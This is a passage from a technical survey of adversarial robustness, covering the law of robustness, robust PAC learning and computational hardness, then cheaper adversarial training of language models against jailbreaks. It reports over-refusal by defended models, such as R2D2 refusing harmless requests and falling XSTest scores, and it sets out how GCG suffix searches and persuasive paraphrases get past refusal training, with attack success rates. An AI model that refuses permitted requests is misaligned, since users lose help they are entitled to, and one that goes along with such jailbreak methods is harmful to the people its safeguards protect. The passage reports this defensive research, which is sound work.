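With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, nd is about 47 million. If we ignore C and Δ/σ, a network with 200,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least √235, or about 15. This lower bound falls to about 4 with 3 million parameters and to 1 with 47 million. For images scaled to length 1, a constant of 15 means a perturbation of length 0.07 could change the output by 1 somewhere, though not necessarily near a real image.

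Peter proves a version of the law with all constants explicit, in which the root is multiplied by Δ/512 and reduced further by a logarithmic factor. For 200,000 parameters and c = 1, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is below 0.03 even if Δ is 1. The theorem also requires nΔ² to be at least 4,096·log(16/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. At δ = 0.05, MNIST meets this condition only if Δ is at least 0.63, but Δ cannot exceed σ², and Bubeck and Sellke suggest thinking of the dataset's noise level as a couple of per cent. Peter has not optimised the constants, and as proved, the law describes how the required size grows but gives no usable size for MNIST.

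Peter also relaxes the assumptions. The rate stays the same for inputs that form a Markov chain instead of being independent, and for distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows if p is not too large relative to n. For networks with K outputs, the guaranteed Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of up to √K, about 3.2 for ten classes, unless the label noise is independent of the input.

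Having nd parameters does not guarantee smoothness either. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who studied two simplified kinds of network. Models with random, fixed features were not robust at any size, while certain networks that behave almost linearly in their weights met the law's bound once p reached the order of nd.

### Smooth interpolation is not robust generalisation

A function can fit its training data smoothly without generalising to new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump of radius 1 at each training input, with height equal to the label. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always more than 1 apart, so each bump is zero at the other training inputs. The function fits every label with a bounded Lipschitz constant and needs only n(d + 1) numbers, which shows that the law is close to the best possible. But a new random input is also nearly always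 more than 1 away from every training input, so the function's output there is zero.

Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between training error, Lipschitz constant and robust generalisation an open problem. They also note that the law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, so early stopping could avoid it.

More and colleagues try to connect the two subjects in their paper of February 2026. They start from the lower bound on the robust generalisation gap given earlier, σ² − (√r + s·ε)², where s is the Lipschitz constant and r the clean training error. They then show that such a gap is possible only if the class of functions is complex enough:

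1. The highest and lowest outputs of a function within the attack radius are themselves functions of x with the same Lipschitz constant, and the worst squared error occurs at one of the two.
2. The Rademacher complexity of the robust losses is therefore at most eight times that of the functions with Lipschitz constant s.
3. That complexity shrinks only as s·n^(−1/d) in high dimensions, so s must be at least of order n^(1/d).

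*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) had already derived this rate for ordinary fitting, without assuming isoperimetry. For n = 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 3.0 if d = 10 and 1.01 if d = 784.

The number of parameters does not appear in this result, so it cannot show how large a network must be to generalise robustly. The guaranteed gap is larger for smoother functions. In the earlier example with σ² = 0.25, it falls from 0.21 at s = 1 to 0.09 at s = 3 and to zero at s = 4. The rougher function's gap can be smaller because its robust training error can be higher, not because it does better on new data.

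More and colleagues also trained 100 convolutional networks on MNIST, varying the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images and the network from about 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters. They squeezed the outputs into the range from −1 to 1, then estimated each network's Lipschitz constant from the steepest slope between any two training images. The estimates grew roughly as n^0.16 · p^0.03. The law of robustness gives n^0.5 · p^(−0.5), and the other rate is n^0.1 for d = 10, so they conclude that the n^0.1 rate fits the data better.

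The measurement may reflect the spacing of the training images more than the networks themselves. Once a network fits its training images, its outputs for two images of different classes are probably close to +1 and −1, so the steepest slope is about 2 divided by the distance between the closest such pair. The distance between the closest pair among n random points in ten dimensions shrinks roughly as n^(−0.2), which would produce an exponent of about 0.2 for any network that fits. The measurement would also miss steeper slopes between a training image and its perturbed copies. Both laws are lower bounds, so slower or faster growth in an estimate like this does not refute either.

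### Class stability

The law of robustness does not transfer directly to classifiers. A classifier's output jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The network's scores can have one, but multiplying the scores by ten changes that constant without changing any decision. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, March 2026) replaces smoothness with class stability, S, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary.

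Their theorem covers a finite class of classifiers and assumes isoperimetry and some regularity of the decision regions. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the role of the parameter count, and suppose p ≥ n. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error that any member of the class has on new data, then with high probability S is at most of order

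√(p/(nd))

or 1/√d, whichever is larger. The proof shows that classifiers with large stability have a low Rademacher complexity, so they cannot fit the training set much better than new data. With p = n and d = 784, the formula gives an average distance of 0.036 for inputs of length about 1. Only when p reaches the order of nd does it allow a distance that does not shrink with the dimension.

For ordinary networks, which have infinitely many possible weights, von Berg and colleagues use the average score margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the scores. This is never larger than class stability. They need the stronger measure because a tiny change in the weights can reverse every decision. For example, the scores 0.01·tanh(x) and −0.01·tanh(x) are almost equal but always have opposite signs.

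In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained networks with hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units until each network fitted at least 99% of the training images. To estimate the distance to the decision boundary, they enlarged an attack on each image until the prediction changed. On CIFAR-10, both measures of stability rose with width and then levelled off, much as test accuracy did.

This supports a link between size and stability, but stability does not measure robust accuracy. It counts the distance to the boundary even when the prediction is wrong, and test accuracy in the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks was only about 50%. Stability is also an average, so it does not show how many images are fragile. If half the images are at distance 0.02 and the other half at 0.38, the average is 0.2, but an attack of length 0.1 succeeds on half of them.

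### Width and measured robust accuracy

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with robust test accuracies that Mądry and colleagues measured on MNIST for networks of different capacity. The table lists those measurements alongside the sizes from the theory, which omit constants and logarithms.

| Event or prediction on MNIST | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Robust fit to the training set, lower bound of Li and colleagues | 6,900 |
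| One parameter per training image | 60,000 |
| Measured robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% | 200,000 |
| Law of robustness, effective dimension 15 to 150 | 900,000 to 9 million |
| Measured robust accuracy reaches about 95% | 3 million |
| Law of robustness, all 784 pixels | 47 million |
| Low robust test error, worst case of Li and colleagues at ε = 0.1 | about 10⁹¹ |

The jump at 200,000 parameters probably reflects a failure of training rather than of generalisation. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks predicted one class for every image, which gives 10% accuracy when there are ten classes. The exponential lower bound does not describe MNIST, where 3 million parameters are enough for 95% accuracy.

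The law comes closer, but its prediction depends on the choice of effective dimension, and Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments used ℓ∞ attacks, while the law is about Euclidean distance. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixels, and predict that good robust models need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robust networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions, which would give 1.4 × 10⁷ × 40, or 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached.

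Rice and colleagues found that wider networks reached higher best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the direction of both results but does not test either, since more capacity could help by making the adversarial loss easier to minimise.

Varying the amount of data as well as the width would be more informative. Under the law, the model size needed for a smooth fit grows in proportion to the number of training images, while Li and colleagues' lower bound on robust test error depends only on the dimension and the separation of the classes.

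Neither result depends on the attack used in training, but the attack could still affect the choice of size. Each update with a single-step attack takes a quarter as many passes as with PGD-7. If the computation per pass is proportional to the number of parameters, the same amount of computation would train a network four times as large. By the law's formula, that halves the lowest possible Lipschitz constant, but training with the weaker attack may not find a network that smooth.

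## Which problems can be learned robustly, and at what computational cost

Even if a network is large enough to represent a robust classifier, training may not find it. Whether an algorithm can find one depends on how many examples it gets and how long it can run. Until 2026, the best learning guarantees that hold for every data distribution required a number of examples that could grow exponentially with the complexity of the class of classifiers. Two preprints from August and September 2026 reduce this to within a constant factor of the number that ordinary learning needs. Their algorithms train many robust classifiers and combine their predictions by vote.

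### Robust PAC learning

These guarantees depend on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers in the plane have d = 3 because they can produce all eight labellings of a triangle's corners, but no set of four points can receive all sixteen. In k dimensions, d = k + 1.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, define its robust version for any threat model, not only balls of radius ε. An example counts as an error if the classifier gets any allowed perturbation of it wrong. Let a be the allowed excess error and δ the allowed probability of failure. A class H is robustly PAC learnable if, for every a and δ above zero, some algorithm and sample size guarantee that

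R(ĥ) ≤ min over h in H of R(h) + a

with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the data distribution. Here ĥ is the classifier that the algorithm returns. In the realisable case, some member of H has zero robust risk.

In ordinary learning, a hypothesis class H is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and an algorithm can learn it by returning the member of H with the fewest training errors. This does not hold in general for robust learning.

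### How minimising the empirical robust risk can fail

Montasser and colleagues construct a class with VC dimension 1 that defeats every proper learner, meaning every algorithm that returns a member of the class. For a sample of m examples, the construction works as follows:

1. Take 3m inputs whose sets of allowed perturbations do not overlap, and give them all the label +1.
2. Each classifier has a weak spot near m of these inputs, a perturbed point that it labels −1. It labels everything else +1, and no two classifiers share a weak spot.
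3. Pick one classifier at random as the target, and draw the data only from the 2m inputs near which it has no weak spot. The target then has zero robust risk.

The VC dimension is at most 1 because no two points can receive all four labellings. Two weak spots of the same classifier always get the same label, and weak spots of different classifiers never both get −1.

If m = 100, a learner given 100 examples sees at most 100 of the 300 inputs. A classifier with zero empirical robust risk has all its 100 weak spots near unseen inputs, and at least half of the unseen inputs belong to the data distribution. So on average, at least 50 of the 200 inputs in the distribution are vulnerable, which gives a robust risk of at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues prove that any proper learner has a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Combining these constructions for all m gives a single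 class that no proper learner can learn robustly, however much data it has.

A majority vote among any three different classifiers solves the problem. At most one classifier outputs −1 at any given point, so the vote is always +1. This majority-vote classifier has zero robust risk, but it isn't in the class.

### Boosting and compression

Montasser and colleagues prove that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension and every threat model. Their proof for the realisable case has four steps:

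1. Take every small subset of the training set, with on the order of d examples each, and find a classifier that is robust on that subset.
2. Expand the training set to include every allowed perturbation. This set may be infinite, but the classifiers from step 1 make only finitely many different patterns of errors on it, so one point per pattern is enough.
3. However one weights these points, some classifier from step 1 has a weighted error below 1/3. Boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to points that earlier classifiers got wrong, combines these classifiers into a vote with at least 5/9 of the votes correct at every point.
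4. Keep a small random selection of the voters that still has a correct majority everywhere. The final classifier then depends on only a few training examples but is robust on all of them, and a classifier compressed in this way must generalise.

The number of voters in step 4 depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which exchanges the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers whose predictions can form every possible pattern as the input varies. The number of examples needed is of order

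(d·d*/a) · log(d·d*/a) + log(1/δ)/a

For linear classifiers, the dual VC dimension d* is about the same as the VC dimension d. In general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when d = 10. In February 2025, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* still described the known sample bounds as exponential in the VC dimension.

The bounds are easier to prove if the attacker has only k options for each input. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, model this as a game between a learner who mixes several classifiers and an attacker who mixes several perturbations. Their bound is of order d·k·log k/a², ignoring the δ term, and also covers a single classifier that minimises the empirical robust risk. For classifiers combined by voting, Montasser and colleagues reduced the factor k·log k to roughly log k.

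Neither factor is small for images. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so k can be as large as 17^3,072, which has a natural logarithm of about 8,700.

### Bagging removes the extra factor

The 2026 preprints replace boosting with bagging, which trains each voter on a random part of the data. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, draws each training set with replacement. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, include each example with probability ½. Both find a classifier with minimal empirical robust risk on each sample and let these classifiers vote. In the realisable case, both need on the order of

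(d + log(1/δ)) / a

examples, with no dependence on d* or k. Without that assumption, Hanneke and Shaeiri replace a with a², and Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. Taking a threat model with no perturbations turns the problem into ordinary learning, so no method could improve on the best ordinary rate for every threat model.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realisable case is short. We call a training example hard if a vote among classifiers trained without it misclassifies some perturbation z of it, and we let q be the number of hard examples.

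1. At least half of the classifiers trained without a hard example are wrong at its z, and every classifier trained with it is right there. Across all random subsets, at least a quarter of the classifiers are therefore wrong at z.
2. It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets produce a classifier that is wrong on at least q/5 of the hard examples.
3. The q perturbations are fixed points, so a class of VC dimension d can produce at most about (2.7q/d)^d different patterns of errors on them.
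4. An error at z means that the subset left out the corresponding example. A pattern with q/5 errors therefore fixes q/5 coin tosses, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets can produce it.

These counts are compatible only if q is at most 60d. The average robust risk of a vote trained on n − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/n, or 1.2% for d = 10 and n = 50,000.

This guarantee is too loose to be useful for large image networks. A network that can fit any labelling of 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, which makes the bound at least 60.

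The result is also compatible with the Gaussian model, where robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning because ordinary learning is unusually easy on that distribution. Linear classifiers through the origin in 10,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of 10,000, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution needs tens of thousands of examples even without an attacker. In the Gaussian model, one example was enough for ordinary accuracy.

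### How many classifiers must vote

Hanneke and Shaeiri's exact vote is impossible to compute because it uses all 2ⁿ subsets, but a random selection with on the order of d* voters is enough, apart from a logarithmic term. Montasser also proves that this number is sometimes unavoidable. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 in which any learner that trains fewer than d* classifiers can have a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however much data it has. With too few classifiers, there is always a pair of inputs with opposite true labels to which each trained classifier gives the same label, so no combination of the classifiers can tell the two inputs apart. In ordinary learning, three classifiers are enough for an optimal vote.

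The lower bound applies to learners that can access the class only by requesting classifiers that minimise empirical robust risk. It is a worst-case bound over classes, and for linear classifiers d* is no larger than d.

### Classes with infinite VC dimension

A finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. For example, if the attacker can change every feature except the first k, a learner can ignore the rest and find a linear classifier using on the order of k examples, even when there are infinitely many features.

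Robust learning can depend on whether the algorithm uses the threat model beyond the training examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, call a learner local if it is given only the perturbations of its training inputs. Adversarial training is local in this sense. In their example, the inputs come in pairs with labels +1 and −1, and a third point lies between each pair. For each pair, a coin toss decides which of the two inputs the attacker can move to that point. A local learner has no information about the tosses for pairs outside its training set, so its average robust risk is at least 1/6. A learner given the whole threat model can label every middle point correctly without any examples.

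Their own learner uses a graph in which each node is a dataset of n examples that some member of the class classifies robustly. An edge connects two datasets that differ in only one example, if the two versions of that example have opposite labels and can be perturbed into the same input. The edge's direction determines how the learner labels that input. The learner chooses directions that limit how many of these labels are wrong for any one dataset. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case average robust risk is at most four times that of any other learner with n examples. The graph also yields a dimension that is finite exactly when a class is robustly learnable. The construction considers every possible dataset, so it is not a practical training method.

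### What this means for adversarial training

The 2019 counterexample shows that minimising the empirical robust risk within one class, as adversarial training approximately does, has no general guarantee. It does not show that this method fails for neural networks. For a fixed architecture with bounded weights and a bounded, continuous loss, the robust generalisation gap vanishes with enough data. The method also succeeds with enough data for linear classifiers under the usual ℓp attacks, because their robust losses have a VC dimension of order d, a 2018 result that Montasser and colleagues cite.

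The theory suggests changing practice by training several networks on random halves of the data and combining their predictions by vote. Weight averaging differs because it still returns a single network from the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether voting would reduce robust overfitting, but they ran no experiments.

Faster attacks would shorten such a test. At the speeds measured in Pan and Yao's benchmark, training ten small networks on half of CIFAR-10 would take about 10 hours with PGD and 2.7 hours with N-FGSM. But the proof for the realisable case requires every voter to be robust on all the examples it trained on. Networks that have suffered catastrophic overfitting don't meet this requirement, so the guarantee doesn't cover a vote among them.

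*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) considers imperfect attacks such as PGD. It shows that the number of successful attacks against an online learner, which updates after each mistake, is at most the learner's general mistake bound. This guarantee covers only the attack the learner faces, not stronger ones.

### Constant labels or true labels

All of these results require the label to stay constant under every allowed perturbation. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare this with a definition that requires the classifier to agree with the true function at every perturbed input.

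To see how much the choice matters, suppose the data consist of 000 and 111, the true label is the first bit, and the attacker may flip one bit.

| Classifier | Robust risk, constant label | Robust risk, true label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three bits | 0 | 1 |
| First bit (the true function) | 1 | 0 |

Flipping any one bit of 000 leaves the majority at 0, so the majority classifier still answers 0 when the first bit is flipped to give 100. The true label of 100 is 1, which makes this answer correct under the constant-label definition but wrong under the true-label one.

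The definitions agree for image perturbations too small to change what a person sees. They differ for attacks that change the correct label, which Bartoldson and colleagues blame for the ceiling they predict on CIFAR-10. If they are right, the ceiling comes from the constant-label definition rather than from a limit on learning.

Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the true-label definition, but it makes learning much harder. Suppose the first two bits are always equal in the data, and the true function is either the first bit or the second. The training labels are the same in both cases, but flipping one of the two bits makes the functions disagree. Any classifier the learner returns has robust risk of at least ½ for one of them. They extend the argument to show that only trivial classes, which contain one function or two that disagree everywhere, can be learned robustly for every distribution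 from a number of examples polynomial in the number of bits. This is consistent with the positive results of Montasser and colleagues, because neither function in the example has zero robust risk under the constant-label definition.

Under the true-label definition, even uniformly random inputs can be difficult. A monotone conjunction is true when all the bits in some chosen set are 1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that learning such functions robustly takes a number of examples exponential in the number of bits the attacker may flip. Take two conjunctions of 20 different bits each, and an attacker who may flip 10 bits:

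- Each conjunction is true for about one input in a million, so 10,000 examples will all be labelled "false" with a probability of about 98%, whichever conjunction is the true function.
- For about 83% of inputs, at least one of the two conjunctions already has 10 or more of its bits set to 1. The attacker can make that one true while the other almost always stays false.

The learner can't distinguish the two conjunctions, so its robust risk averaged over them is at least about 40%. Gourdeau and colleagues show that a polynomial number of examples is enough if the attacker can flip only on the order of log n of the n bits.

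A weaker definition of robustness allows errors on a small share of the perturbations around each input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that this can reduce the number of training examples needed. For any share s up to 0.3, there is a class for which learning to resist every perturbation takes on the order of log(1/s)/a² examples, while allowing errors on a share s takes only on the order of 1/a², as in ordinary learning. But an attacker who searches for the remaining errors can still find them.

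### When computation is the obstacle

Learning a robust classifier can take too long even with enough data. Finding the worst perturbation for a network is NP-hard, and finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard even when the worst perturbation is easy to compute.

Linear classifiers provide both a positive and a negative example. If some linear classifier is robust on all the training data, a learner can find one by solving

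yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every i

Finding a linear classifier that is robust to ℓ∞ attacks on every example is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. If no such classifier exists, the learner has to minimise the number of errors instead, which is NP-hard for linear classifiers even without an attacker. Practical methods avoid this problem by minimising a smoother loss.

Some tasks are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but computationally hard to learn robustly. Let c be a function on n bits that is hard to learn from random examples, and let the attacker flip up to r bits. A simple construction turns c into such a task:

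1. Write each bit of x as 2r + 1 copies, then append the correct label c(x) as one extra bit.
2. An ordinary classifier only has to read the extra bit, which gives perfect accuracy.
3. The attacker can flip the extra bit but cannot change the majority of any group of copies. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists, one that recovers x by majority and computes c(x).
4. Suppose an algorithm could find a robust classifier quickly. To predict c on a new x, encode x with an arbitrary extra bit. The result is at most one flip from the correct encoding, so the robust classifier returns c(x). The algorithm would therefore have learned c quickly, which contradicts the assumption that c is hard to learn.

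With n = 100 and r = 5, the encoded input has 1,101 bits, and one of them contains all the easily learned information. Gourdeau and colleagues likewise prove that robust learning can be hard, assuming only that some ordinary learning problem is hard. They also report that Bubeck and colleagues and, separately, Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan had used cryptographic assumptions to find tasks that are hard to learn robustly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) instead derives hardness for ordinary learning from NP-hardness, by limiting the number of examples as well as the time. The encoding above uses no extra examples, so it would carry such a trade-off over to robust learning.

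Other work considers only statistical query algorithms, which learn without access to individual examples. Such an algorithm queries the average of some function over the data distribution and receives an approximate answer, much as training on large batches uses averaged gradients. Gourdeau and colleagues credit Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) with proving that the number of queries needed for robust learning can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

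The encoding gives a simple example if c is a parity function, which indicates whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd number of ones. About n examples are enough to identify the set, but statistical query algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn parity. An algorithm with access to individual examples can find the set quickly by solving a system of linear equations, so hardness for statistical query algorithms does not rule out every efficient method.

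### Does hardness explain adversarial examples?

Limited computation may explain why image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. People recognise slightly altered photographs, so robust classifiers for them seem to exist. Networks easily reach high ordinary accuracy on photographs, but their robust accuracy remains much lower. Some artificially constructed tasks show the same combination, and there the cause is provably a lack of computation. If photographs present the same difficulty, adversarial examples might persist however well researchers design their training methods.

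However, the constructions only prove that such tasks exist. They place an easy, fragile clue beside information that is deliberately hard to decode, and nobody has shown that photographs have this structure. People also recognise photographs quickly, which suggests that computing a robust answer is feasible, though learning to do so may still be hard.

High robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not rule out computational hardness as a cause of the robust generalisation gap, because a large network could robustly memorise the training examples in the encoded task and still fail on new ones. The effect of additional data is more informative. If CIFAR-10 were as hard as the cryptographic tasks, no efficient algorithm could learn it robustly from any feasible amount of data. However, extra and generated images have substantially raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same basic training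 method. These gains show that a shortage of data accounted for some of the earlier gap, though computational hardness may still account for part of what remains.

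## Cheaper adversarial training for language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In a jailbreak, an attacker rewords or extends such a request until the model answers it. Adversarial training searches for these altered requests and trains the model to refuse them too. This search, called the attack, takes most of the computation, as it does for images, but a strong attack needs far more computation on text than on images.

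### Why attacks on text are slow

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a vector called its embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but an attacker can only choose tokens. A small step along the gradient usually ends at a vector that does not match any token's embedding, so PGD on the embeddings does not produce text.

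The attacker has to search instead. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a request. The attacker can use the gradient to pick promising replacements, but the linear approximation it provides is unreliable over the distance between two tokens, so the attack must run the model on many candidates and keep the best. The standard attack of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), optimises a suffix added to the request. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG uses hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for one attack.

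R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model on GCG suffixes. To save computation, it updates its suffixes only once every several training steps. *MixAT* (2025) reports that R2D2 still takes more than 100 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search by attacking the embeddings directly. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses harmful requests x, each with a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. One round of training works as follows:

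1. Convert the request to embeddings and add a perturbation δᵢ to each one.
2. Take ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely, keeping the length of each δᵢ within ε.
3. Update the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, given the perturbed request.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model stays useful.

With an ordinary question x_u and its answer y_u, the loss is

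−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u)

Without the last term, the model can learn to refuse everything. The second term could fall indefinitely, so Xhonneux and colleagues almost stop rewarding further decreases in the first two terms once they pass a cut-off. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations, because its loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

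Step 2 solves the inner maximisation only approximately, because it searches for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely, while the training loss also depends on the refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues considered a separate attack for each term but left it for future work because of the extra computation.

The threat model in training also differs from the one in use. The radius ε was 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of that length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, which is at least 14 times the radius, so the ball around a token probably contains no other token. A suffix also adds tokens that were not in the request. A low robust risk inside the ball therefore does not guarantee robustness to text attacks. In experiments on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, however, CAT and CAPO substantially reduced the success of GCG and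 of two attacks that generate more varied jailbreaks.

### How much computation and usefulness CAT costs

R2D2 needs about 128.5 times as many forward and backward passes as CAT to find one adversarial example, and 299 times as many for the whole training run. If forward and backward passes are counted separately, CAT's ten attack steps take 20 passes, so R2D2 would take about 2,570 per example.

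He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller ratio in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They turned language models into text classifiers and counted the arithmetic operations in each training step. R2D2 needed 20 times as many operations as CAT on a model with 8 billion parameters, but only four to five times as many on two smaller models. Their version of R2D2 keeps a pool of earlier attacks and refreshes it during training. How much computation CAT saves therefore depends on how thoroughly the discrete method searches.

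Earlier comparisons of usefulness favoured R2D2 because they left out the model's chat format, which the safety tests used. When Xhonneux and colleagues used that format for 40 harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, R2D2 often refused them.

CAT can also seriously degrade a model's answers. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026), a judge model compared answers with those of an older reference model. The judge preferred Mistral-7B's answers 91% of the time before CAT and 16% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure fell only from 91% to 77%. This damage may not show up in multiple-choice tests. In the *MixAT* experiments, CAT lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only from 56.2% to 54.5%, but its score on XSTest, which uses harmless requests that sound harmful,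 fell from 98.8% to 50.0%.

### Hidden layers and smaller attack models

Latent adversarial training (LAT), developed by Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al., perturbs the activations in a hidden layer instead of the embeddings. He et al. found that LAT needs slightly less computation than CAT, but an eight-step attack still takes about two-thirds of the total. They reduce the computation further with two changes.

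The first change affects the weight update. He and colleagues freeze the network and train a small correction to the activations h at one layer:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R selects a few directions, and the correction replaces the part of h in those directions with the learned values Wh + b. Only about 0.01% of the parameters need training. The correction has to cover every token the attack can change, because the attention layers carry information from earlier tokens into the last one. On the smallest model, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20 tokens.

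The second change is to compute the perturbation on a smaller copy of the network, called a surrogate, and then apply it to the full network. To build the surrogate, He and colleagues remove the quarter of neurons in the feed-forward layers with the smallest product of activation and gradient. Using the surrogate cuts the computation per training step by about 20% but raises the GCG attack's success rate from 26% to 33%.

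The defence fails with a worse surrogate. GCG succeeded 89% of the time when the surrogate was missing half the neurons, and 95% when it was missing a randomly chosen quarter. Perturbations from a poor surrogate probably have little effect on the full network, so training on them does little to improve its robustness, as with ineffective single-step attacks in image models.

The table gives results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Computation is in trillions of operations per training step.

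| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, GCG success | Computation | Qwen-2.5-3B, GCG success | Computation | Pythia-1.4B, GCG success | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 58% | 3,750 | 35% | 331 | 19% | 162 |
| CAT | 8% | 185 | 35% | 76 | 19% | 32 |
| LAT | 2% | 167 | 10% | 66 | 14% | 29 |
| He and colleagues | 15% | 140 | 26% | 39 | 33% | 20 |

All of these classifiers kept an accuracy of at least 94% on unaltered reviews. He and colleagues report an average saving of 29.6% over LAT, ranging from 16% on Llama to 41% on Qwen, but GCG succeeded more often than with LAT on all three models. The increase was larger for random suffixes on Qwen, whose success rate rose from 6% with LAT to 38%. The method cut peak memory use by 57% to 74% and made training steps 13% to 32% faster. He and colleagues did not test it on models that write free text, where refusing too often would also matter.

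### Adding paraphrases

Embedding perturbations do not cover all the ways to reword a request. In MixAT, another model first paraphrases the harmful request persuasively, and training then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of x, the threat model becomes

{ x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

A fixed share of the training batches uses paraphrases, and the rest use the original requests. A variant called DualAT trains on both paraphrases and embedding perturbations, but never applies the two to the same request.

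*MixAT* reports the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeds, the same worst-case count that AutoAttack uses for images. The results for Zephyr-7B are:

| Training | Paraphrase attack | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 30.0% | 33.6% |
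| CAT | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| LAT, first version | 62.5% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| LAT, second version | 30.0% | 20.0% | 52.5% | 45.0% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 97.5% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 56.4% |

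Training on only one kind of attack left the model open to others. R2D2 stopped GCG but not paraphrases, and training on paraphrases alone did the reverse. Combining paraphrases with embedding perturbations brought most of the improvement, whether or not the two were applied to the same request. DualAT and MixAT differ by only three of the 40 test requests. With so few requests, MixAT's 15% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 30%.

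MixAT takes about as long to train as CAT. Adding GCG suffixes protects three more requests out of 40, but it takes eight times the computation and lowers the XSTest score by almost 18 points. MixAT can also make a model refuse too much. On Llama3-8B, it lowered the XSTest score from 98.0% to 40.0%.

WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT. It keeps the attack and changes how training combines the losses of different examples. Instead of their mean, it minimises

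t · log( mean of exp(loss / t) )

apart from a term that does not depend on the weights. This comes from minimising the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data that stay close to equal weights, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures closeness. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, a temperature t of 10 gives the hardest example 33% of the weight, and t = 1 gives it 95%.

The change adds little computation. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the average attack success rate from 44.1% with CAPO to 20.6%. The gains over MixAT were small because few attacks on MixAT still succeeded. On Zephyr-7B, the average fell from 1.25%, or two of 160 attacks, to zero. One version eliminated successful attacks on a CAT-trained Llama-3-8B, but that model scored only 65% on harmless requests.

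### Short training suffixes and a simplified model

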